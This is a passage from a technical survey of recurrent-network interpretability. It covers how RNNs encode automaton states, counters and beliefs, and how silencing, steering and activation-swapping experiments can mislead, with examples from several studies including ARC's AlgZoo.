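The stages lasted between 550 and 5,100 training updates. All six networks then reached about 99% accuracy or more, although one LSTM later lost that accuracy. Three GRUs trained with a higher learning rate never went through such a stage and were still below 4% accuracy after 40,000 updates.

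A network can also finish training with merged states. One GRU trained on the larger group of all 120 rearrangements of five objects ended at 33% accuracy and still could not tell three states apart.

Zhang and Li found no classes of this kind in standard Transformers, which process many positions in parallel. Their Transformers merged states only in ways that let us combine summaries of separate stretches of input. For example, if we know whether each half of a sequence made an even or odd number of swaps, we can work out whether the whole sequence made an even or odd number. But knowing where each half would move a cup from position 1 doesn't always tell us where the whole sequence would move it, because the first half may leave the cup in position 2. Zhang and Li treat this as an observed difference, not a law, and one Transformer with added feedback did pass through a stage that a recurrent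 network could have had.

### How merged states look to an analyst

At the 20-class stage, a decoder fitted to all 60 labels would be right about a third of the time if the hidden vectors contain nothing that separates states within a class. The same accuracy could come from a noisy or badly trained network, but here the decoder could still identify the class almost perfectly. A confusion matrix would distinguish the two cases, because the errors would fall into blocks of three states from the same class.

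Clustering would mislead in a similar way. Twenty perfectly separate clusters would each contain three states, so their ambiguity on the scale used earlier would be log₆₀ 3 = 0.27 instead of 0. Setting k-means to find 60 clusters would only split the real clusters arbitrarily.

A better test compares the network's predictions directly, without a decoder. Zhang and Li gave one LSTM and one GRU histories ending in each of the 60 states, followed by the same continuation. The networks' predictions agreed at least 99.5% of the time when the histories were in the same class, and at most 1.2% of the time otherwise. This test applies the definition of a state to the network's answers instead of the correct ones, and it gives 20 states. The mergers that Michalenko and colleagues proposed for their networks are based on decoding errors, which are weaker evidence.

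### States at the corners of a dodecahedron

To see how the networks store the 20 classes, Zhang and Li averaged the hidden vectors in each class and looked for the directions in which the averages differed most. Three directions were enough in all three GRUs and one LSTM. In this three-dimensional space, the 20 averages lay almost exactly at the corners of a regular dodecahedron, a solid with 12 pentagonal faces.

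Each input rotates the dodecahedron, moving every class's corner to the corner of the next class. In all six networks, rotations of the averages matched the correct moves with a relative squared error of at most 0.23%. When the researchers assigned the next classes at random, the error was at least 65%.

If inputs act as rotations, the group determines the shape. The 60 rotations of a dodecahedron combine in the same way as the 60 members of A5. The three members of H leave their own class unchanged, so that class's point must lie on the axis that their rotations leave fixed. This axis passes through two opposite corners of the dodecahedron, and applying all 60 rotations to one corner gives all 20 corners. No representation of this kind can fit into fewer than three dimensions. This explains why the points form a dodecahedron, but not why training finds a code based on rotations.

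Individual hidden vectors were scattered around the corners. With each symbol, their deviation from the average, after rotation, shrank to between 36% and 60% of its previous size, so these networks also correct small errors.

Swapping parts of the hidden vectors showed that the networks use these directions. Zhang and Li took 2,000 pairs of sequences that were in different classes at step 50. In each pair, they replaced one sequence's components along the leading directions with those of the other sequence (the donor), then ran the network on the first sequence's remaining 50 inputs. In 90.0–99.9% of cases, the later predictions were in the class that the donor would have reached with those inputs. Replacing the whole layer raised this rate by at most 2.5 percentage points. When they replaced everything except the components along the leading directions, the predictions stayed in the original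 class 89.1–99.9% of the time.

The other two LSTMs needed seven directions, which split into three-dimensional and four-dimensional parts. The four-dimensional part roughly encoded the position of a single object. Swapping only the three-dimensional part transferred the donor's class 16–17% of the time, swapping only the four-dimensional part 20–21%, and swapping both more than 99%. A three-dimensional plot of either network would therefore have left out part of the state.

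### What one unit would see

Zhang and Li did not report how single units respond to each class, but we can calculate this from the dodecahedron. Because the 20 averages lie in three dimensions, a unit's average activation for each class depends only on how far that class's corner lies along one direction. The table gives these distances as fractions of the dodecahedron's radius.

| Direction the unit follows | Values | Classes at each value |
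|---|---|---|
| Through the centres of opposite faces | ±0.795, ±0.188 | 5 |
| Through opposite corners | ±1, ±0.745, ±0.333 | 1, 3 and 6 |
| A typical direction | 20 different values | 1 |

A unit that follows the line through two faces would have four clear levels, each containing five classes, or 15 of the 60 states. An analyst might mistake these levels for four states. The unit gives only 2 of the 4.3 bits needed to identify the class, and the best guess from it is correct 20% of the time.

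The four levels aren't states of a smaller machine either. If they were, they would be the right cosets of a subgroup of A5 with 15 members, and A5 has no such subgroup. Some histories at the same level must therefore move to different levels on the same input. An analyst could detect this by recording which levels follow each level on each input.

In a typical direction, the unit has a different average for each of the 20 classes, which in principle is enough to identify the class, but these averages all fall within a range of less than two radii, so neighbouring ones are less than 0.11 radii apart on average. In Zhang and Li's six networks, the squared deviation of hidden vectors from their class averages was between 1.5% and 6.6% of the vectors' squared length. If this deviation is spread evenly over three directions, it is typically 0.07 to 0.15 radii along each, enough to blur neighbouring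 classes together. Activity outside the three directions would add more noise. A decoder that combines many units can cancel that noise and recover all three coordinates, so the class can be easy to decode even if no single unit shows it clearly.

### Counting without a fixed number of states

With a count, a single unit can be the best place to look, but its values don't form a fixed set of states. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, explained how one number in an LSTM's cell state can count. The update is:

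cₜ = fₜ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ gₜ

The forget gate fₜ sets how much of the old value the cell keeps, and the input gate iₜ sets how much of the candidate gₜ it adds. If both gates are at 1 and the candidate is 1 after an a and −1 after a b, the cell holds the number of a's minus the number of b's. The gates and the candidate only have to saturate, which makes this solution fairly easy to learn. A GRU has no equally simple solution, because its activations stay between −1 and 1.

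In *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting*, Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019) found that an LSTM with one hidden unit could learn to recognise balanced brackets. The value of its cell rose at every opening bracket and fell at every closing one. They also trained an LSTM with eight units on six kinds of brackets mixed together, and in their plots, six of the cells each followed the depth of one kind of bracket.

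Training length mattered less for LSTMs than for other networks. With three hidden units and training strings of up to 50 brackets, the median LSTM was 100% accurate on strings of 52 to 100 brackets. The median GRU was 84% accurate and the median Elman network 7%.

An analyst who reads only the LSTM's hidden activation could miss the count. The usual LSTM applies tanh to the cell value before the output gate, so when that gate is open, counts of 5 and 6 are 1 apart in the cell but less than 0.0001 apart in the hidden activation.

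Dividing the cell's range into bins also causes a problem. Suppose the analyst gives each count from 0 to 9 its own bin and puts all larger counts in a final bin. Reading a b then moves a count of 10 to the bin for 9 but leaves a count of 11 in the final bin, so the final bin has no single next state after a b. Adding more bins moves the problem to a higher count.

Real counters are also slightly inaccurate. Weiss and colleagues give the example of a cell that rises by 0.99 and falls by only 0.98. Here is what it would do on four inputs:

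| Input | True count | Cell value | Nearest whole number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 a's | 60 | 59.40 | 59 |
| 100 a's, then 40 b's | 60 | 59.80 | 60 |
| 100 a's, then 100 b's | 0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 100 a's, then 101 b's | −1 | 0.02 | 0 |

The same count can fall into different bins, depending on how the network reached it. The last row also matches how a trained network failed. Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM with 10 units to accept strings of a's followed by equally many b's, with runs of up to 100. It worked for runs of up to 256, but on longer ones it began to accept strings with one b too many. It was 100% accurate on random test strings, compared with 87% for a GRU.

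A decoder should therefore estimate the count as a number instead of choosing from a list of states. A classifier fitted on counts up to 20 has no label for 21, even if the network represents 21 well.

### A counter spread over several units

Larger networks don't always give a count its own unit. Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained GRUs and LSTMs to read up to 20 tokens and then produce the same number of response tokens. In one LSTM with 20 hidden units, two units closely followed the count. Copying both activations from another run should have made the network continue from that run's count, but this worked in only 39.9% of trials. Copying the value along one learned direction that combined all the units worked in 82.6%.

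Their results also show how a flexible search can find whatever states an analyst has in mind. One program for this task keeps a single count that goes up and then down. Another keeps two counts that only go up, one of tokens read and one of responses. With a flexible linear map, Grant and colleagues could control GRUs through the variables of either program with over 95% accuracy. The single count is the difference between these two counts, so the same activations can support both descriptions.

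An analyst can still learn something definite about a network that has no finite automaton. Finer grids kept producing larger machines for the network that Blair and Pollack trained on repetitions of 10, but a small early machine was enough to infer that the network rejects every string ending in 1. The next machine showed that it accepts every repetition of 10 and rejects everything ending in 110. These rough machines can list several possible next states for one symbol, but if all of them lead to rejection, the network must reject too.

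### When the state is a probability

In some tasks, no network can determine the state with certainty from its inputs. Suppose a hidden switch is equally likely to be on or off and never changes, and the network receives readings that are correct 80% of the time. If it has received k more "on" than "off" readings, the probability that the switch is on is 4ᵏ / (4ᵏ + 1). For k = 0, 1, 2 and 3, this gives 50%, 80%, 94% and 98%. The switch has two states, but a network that predicts the next reading as well as possible needs a different internal state for every value of k.

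A belief is the probability of each state given everything seen so far. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) points out that the belief is always certain when an automaton starts in a known state and each symbol determines the next state. If the input reveals the state only partly, the network has to keep a graded belief. The paper argues that linear recurrent models have trouble keeping such beliefs stable unless they rescale the beliefs with a nonlinear step or receive only restricted kinds of evidence.

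Trained networks learn graded beliefs. In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025), Elman networks, GRUs and LSTMs learned to predict the next symbol of several random processes. A linear map could turn their activations into the correct beliefs, including for processes with more than a few possible beliefs.

A decoder fitted to the switch's true position would be only 80% accurate after one reading, even if the network used the evidence perfectly. A cluster boundary at 50% would also group a belief of 51% with one of 99%, although the next few readings could easily reverse the first but not the second. A fairer test compares the decoded probability with the correct belief at each step.

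## Does the network use the state that a readout reports?

The network does not necessarily use the state that a readout reports. A readout can give the right state at every step even if the network gets its answers from other units. Interventions can test whether the network uses that state, but their results are easy to misread, so each kind of intervention needs its own control.

### Correct but idle

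A unit that tracks the state can have no effect on the rest of the network, like the idle unit added to the parity network earlier, which has no outgoing weights. It can also be one of several copies, so that the others make up for it if it is removed. Or it can be used only to produce the current output, like the five units in the base-4 adder that barely feed back into the hidden layer. Changing one of those five could make the current digit wrong, but the later digits should still be right. A test of whether the network uses a unit as memory therefore has to check later answers as well as the current one.

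Poor decoding doesn't show that activations are unimportant either. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, decoders recovered little about the count from the activations for the objects, yet replacing those activations changed the predictions. In the final layer, decoders could read the count from the objects' activations, but replacing them no longer affected the predictions.

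The table lists three common interventions.

| Intervention | Controls | Wrong conclusion it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Silencing a unit | hold it at its average; silence random units | no harm, so the unit carries nothing |
| Moving the hidden vector along a decoded direction | random directions; several step sizes | no effect, so the network doesn't use the state |
| Replacing a state with one from another run | a donor in the same state; random directions | a full swap works, so the network uses the decoded part |

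### Silencing a unit

To silence a unit, an analyst runs the network twice on the same input, holds the unit at a fixed value (usually 0) in the second run, and compares the answers.

Silencing one unit at a time can mislead when the network contains copies of a unit. Suppose the two-unit parity network has two copies of u and uses their average wherever it used u before. Holding either copy at 0 leaves every answer correct, on strings of any length, so an analyst would conclude that neither copy matters. But setting both to 0 gives the same hidden vector, (0, 0, −1), for an odd count and for an even count after a 0, so the network can no longer distinguish them. Silencing units in groups would reveal that the network depends on the copies.

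A harmful ablation can also mislead, because the network may depend on a unit that carries no information about the state. Suppose the parity network gets its constants from a unit w that is always 1, so its equations contain −5w and −15w instead of −5 and −15. Holding w at 0 makes u and v equal from the next step on, and the network then answers "even" for every input. Holding w at its average, 1, changes nothing, so the average is a better choice than 0. Silencing random sets of the same number of units gives a baseline for how much harm to expect.

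The choice of test inputs also matters, because removing one of the long-range number units in the language model seriously harmed performance only when the subject was plural.

Even a well-controlled ablation can fail to detect that a network uses what was removed. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) removed the directions from which decoders read bracket nesting depth. It compared the effect with a baseline of random sets of 2 to 64 directions and found that the model did not need the decoded ones. But edits inside the attention mechanism, which selects the earlier symbols that the model draws on, showed that the same directions help compute that selection.

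### Moving along a decoded direction

To test this, an analyst fits a linear decoder, finds the direction that raises one state's score relative to another's, and adds a multiple of it to the hidden vector at one step. The network then continues on its original input. If it uses that direction, its later outputs should match those the automaton would produce from the state whose score was raised.

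In the parity network, the decoder outputs Odd when u − v is greater than 1, so the direction is (1, −1). Adding this to the Even vector (−1, −1) gives (0, −2). No tanh unit can reach −2, but the update depends only on u − v, which is now 2, as it is in Odd. The network therefore produces the same answers from then on as it would from Odd.

Adding twice as much gives (1, −3). The decoder reports Odd with even higher confidence, but if the next symbol is 0, both units become 1, and (1, 1) is an Even vector. An analyst who tried only the larger step might conclude that the network does not use this direction.

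An edit that changes the network's current answer may not change its memory. This happens if the edited direction overlaps with the output weights but not the recurrent ones. Comparing the edit with random directions of the same length wouldn't reveal this, but checking later answers would.

When an edit has no effect, the analyst needs evidence that this kind of edit can have an effect. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) used a decoder's direction to push a language model's activations towards a chosen answer. The method failed a preplanned check, so the study drew no conclusion either way from the result. It then copied whole activation vectors from one position in the model's reasoning to another. The model then had a 70.0% probability of mentioning the copied answer next, compared with 27.7% for the original answer.

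*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar gap between decoding accuracy and effect on behaviour in a recurrent model that solves Sudokus and mazes. Linear decoders could read features of the solution with about 90% accuracy at the final step, but removing the decoders' directions changed the model's behaviour about as little as removing random ones. Interventions on the whole state had much larger effects. The model may use other directions or hold copies of the information. In the Sokoban network, edits along decoded directions also changed the player's next move less often than direct edits to the channels.

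### Replacing a state with one from another run

The analyst runs the network on two inputs and copies all or part of the hidden vector from one run, the donor, into the other. The second run then continues on its own input. To predict the result, the analyst starts the automaton in the donor's state and runs it on the same remaining symbols.

Copying a donor's entire memory into a one-layer network guarantees that the network will give the same answers the donor would have given on the same symbols. A full swap therefore shows only that the analyst copied the memory correctly. Copying only the part that the readout uses is the informative test.

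In the parity network, copying either u or v alone between Odd and Even vectors transfers the donor's state half of the time on random strings. Similarly, swapping only one part of the state rarely transferred the class in the two LSTMs that needed seven directions to store cosets.

Copying a unit's value from a donor in the same state as the recipient should change no later answers. But (−1, −1) and (1, 1) are both Even, and copying u from the first into the second gives (−1, 1), a vector the network never produces. If the next symbol is a 1, the network then moves to an Even vector instead of an Odd one, and every later answer is wrong. This control therefore detects errors caused by an impossible combination of activations rather than by a change of state.

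*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) studies this problem more generally. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining models that score answers, checks for it automatically by measuring how far an edited vector is from the normal ones, allowing for how much activations usually vary together. It flags distances above 2. If a flagged edit also has at least a tenth of the original effect, the library labels that effect as possibly spurious. The cutoff would need to be higher for large hidden vectors, because a normal vector with 100 activations is typically at a distance of about 10. An unusual vector can also have a genuine effect, as (0, −2) does in the parity network.

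*Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026) uses two further controls. One compares replacing four selected directions with replacing four random ones. The other replaces the whole state to check that the model can respond to an edit at that point.

Partial replacement can also show which part of a memory matters. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026), agents typically needed about 250 steps to settle into stable behaviour in a navigation task. Giving them a hidden vector from a run that had already settled reduced this to about 50. When the researchers randomised the directions in that vector most correlated with the task and kept the rest, settling again took about 250 steps.

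### Units that start a change of state

Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, used silencing to find out how a network switches between states. A hidden Markov model changes state at random and emits symbols with probabilities that depend on the state. Their simplest model has two states and a 5% chance of switching at each step. One state emits symbol 1 with 99% probability, and the other emits symbol 3 with the same probability.

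Torre and colleagues trained networks with 150 ReLU units to produce sequences with the same statistics. The networks received only random noise as input, so no input string determined a correct state at each step. The researchers identified a network's current state by its most likely output symbol.

With the noise switched off, the activity settled at a single point from every random start. The network therefore had no separate resting point for each state, unlike the robust automata that Casey described. With noise, the hidden vector moved around a loop in one direction and lingered in two slow regions, one for each common symbol. Torre and colleagues divided the loop by the average number of steps before the most likely symbol changed:

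| Part of the loop | Average steps before the symbol changes | Effect of fresh noise |
|---|---|---|
| Slow region | more than 8 | runs from the same point spread apart |
| Kick-zone, at the edge of a slow region | 2 to 8 | small pushes can start a switch |
| Fast transition | fewer than 2 | runs follow nearly the same path |

Noise therefore largely determines when the network leaves a state but has little effect on how it crosses to the next.

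The number of slow regions doesn't always equal the number of hidden states. When the states formed a chain, with symbol probabilities changing gradually from one end to the other, networks trained on three, four or five states formed no extra slow regions. They produced the finer differences by changing how the loop maps to the outputs, so counting slow regions would undercount the states. When three states could each lead to any other, the network formed a separate loop for each pair.

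In the two-state network, Torre and colleagues identified six "kick neurons", three for each direction of switching. Each neuron's total input is strongly negative in the slow region that the network is about to leave, approaches zero in the kick-zone, and becomes positive during the transition. Two larger groups, with about 70 units in all, accumulate the noise and drive the kick neurons.

A unit that marks a state stays on throughout it, but one that marks a change is on only briefly, so it is a poor readout of the current state. If the state has a 5% chance of switching at each step, a unit that is on only for the first step after each switch from state A to state B would identify the state just 52.5% of the time. A search for units that indicate the state would discard it, even if it caused every switch.

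The main text emphasises the kick neurons' activity at the start of a switch, but plots in the appendix show that their inputs stay positive in the next slow region. Each group therefore seems to be off in one state and on in the other, so a threshold on one of these units should give a reasonable readout of the state as well as an early sign of a switch.

Silencing the kick neurons, or removing the noise that reached them through the larger groups, trapped the network in its current slow region. Doubling the kick neurons' activity carried the network past its target. Each comparison used the same starting vectors and the same noise as an undisturbed run. In the control, altering units outside the noise-accumulating groups did not disrupt switching. Silencing random groups of three units would have been a closer control for silencing the kick neurons.

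These results show that the network needs the kick neurons to switch, but silencing alone doesn't show that they start the switch, because Torre and colleagues altered them throughout each 60-step run. The network may have stayed where it was because nothing started a switch, or because nothing could hold it in the next state. The second explanation is possible because the neurons in each group excite one another and inhibit the other group, which would help them stay on. Silencing the kick neurons only after a switch would help to separate the two explanations.

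### Replacing a vector with a cluster centre

Wu, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking*, tested whether a cluster can replace the exact hidden vector. They trained a network with 12 hidden units to predict the next letter in sequences where the word ABCD appeared among runs of E's. They clustered each unit's activations separately and wrote every hidden vector as a string of 12 cluster numbers. A lookup table that mapped these strings to input letters was perfectly accurate on test data.

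In the example table, A, B, C and D have one string each, while E has 12. The 12 strings for E may not be redundant. The runs of E's had random lengths from 1 to 20, so the chance that A comes next rises from 5% after one E to 100% after 20. To predict as well as possible, a network has to keep track of how many E's have occurred so far in the run.

In one experiment, the hidden vector was replaced with the one for A, B or C, and the network was given B, C or D, respectively, as its next input. It correctly predicted C, D or E. This is weak evidence that the hidden vector matters, because the input changed too. In ABCD, each letter already determines the next one, and the network's output layer receives the input directly.

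A second experiment separated the two better. Wu and colleagues trained two identical networks on the words ABCD, GHI and JKLMN, then continued training on a new word, ABCDLMN. Whenever one of the networks read D, they replaced its hidden vector with the cluster centre for K after J, so that it predicted L instead of E. They made no replacements in the other network, and in a further control they replaced only the input.

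The network with replaced hidden vectors predicted the new sequence more accurately than an otherwise identical network without the replacements, while replacing the input alone was ineffective. Wu and colleagues show the advantage as learning curves and don't give a single number for it. Their choice of vector guarantees part of the advantage, because they picked one that produces the right answer at the one new junction in the word. Using the centre of an unrelated cluster instead would show how much of the advantage depends on that choice.

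The success of a cluster centre is also weak evidence that this network has discrete states. The network's update and output scores are linear, with no squashing function, so the average of several hidden vectors gives the average of their scores. If every vector in a cluster leads to the same prediction, their average must lead to it too. (Clustering units separately can give a centre slightly different from this average.) In a tanh network, the average could lead to a different prediction, so the same experiment would be more informative.

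### Reading units is not explaining the network

Even when analysts know what a unit computes and that the network uses it, they may be far from explaining the whole computation. The Alignment Research Center released *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, in January 2026. The best-studied are one-layer ReLU networks that read a sequence of numbers and give the position of the second largest.

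| Hidden units | Numbers in sequence | Parameters | Accuracy | ARC's understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | about 99.99% | full |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | more or less full |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | partial |

ARC requires an explanation to estimate the network's accuracy by reasoning from the weights, without assuming that untested inputs behave like tested ones. For the smallest network, ARC divided the possible inputs into six regions and calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The number of regions grows exponentially with sequence length, so this method is impractical for the largest of the three networks.

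ARC did work out what five of that network's 16 units compute. After rescaling, and ignoring small weights, the new activations of units 2, 4, 6 and 7 on reading x are:

n₂′ = ReLU(n₂ + n₄)

n₄′ = ReLU(x − n₂ − n₄)

n₆′ = ReLU(n₂ − x)

n₇′ = ReLU(n₂ + n₄ − x)

Unit 1 combines all four: n₁′ = ReLU(n₂ + n₄ + n₆ − n₇ − x). Starting from zero, this is what the units do on the sequence 3, 5, 4, 1:

| Number read | Unit 2 | Unit 4 | Unit 6 | Unit 7 | Unit 1 |
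|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Unit 2 holds the largest number before the latest one, or 0 if none was positive. Unit 4 holds the amount by which the latest number raises that maximum. Unit 7 holds the current maximum minus the latest number. Unit 6 holds the same difference with the second-latest number left out of the maximum, and unit 1 does so with the third-latest left out. At the last step, the latest number is 1. Adding it to unit 7's value gives the maximum, 5, and adding it to unit 1's value gives the second-largest number, 4, because unit 1 leaves out the 5.

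These readings come from the weights, so they are better founded than correlations. ARC used the same idea to build a 22-unit network by hand that is 99% accurate. But most of the other 11 units in the trained network have denser connections, and ARC could not match most of the trained network's units to those in the handmade one. The descriptions of the five units are approximate, and ARC had not calculated how the errors affect the answers.

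Commenters made some progress on the problem. Martin Keane reported that almost every ablation badly reduced the network's accuracy, which suggests that the network uses all its units. Setting every input except the two largest to zero raised accuracy to 100%, so the network's mistakes depend on the smaller numbers. Another commenter found that the recurrent inputs to units 1, 6, 7 and 8 closely follow a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with weights that depend on how long ago the largest number appeared.

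Such a fit doesn't meet ARC's standard because it relies on observed activations. In a later post, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher rules out even assuming that two units are correlated because they were correlated on 100 samples. Most analysts don't need a standard this strict. If they predict what changing a unit will do, they can test the prediction on new inputs without deriving the whole network's accuracy from its weights.

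A network is much easier to explain completely when it has few discrete states, as in Anselmi's two-unit adder, where six cases were enough. The networks in ARC's second-largest task have to store numbers that can take any value, so no short list of states describes their memory.
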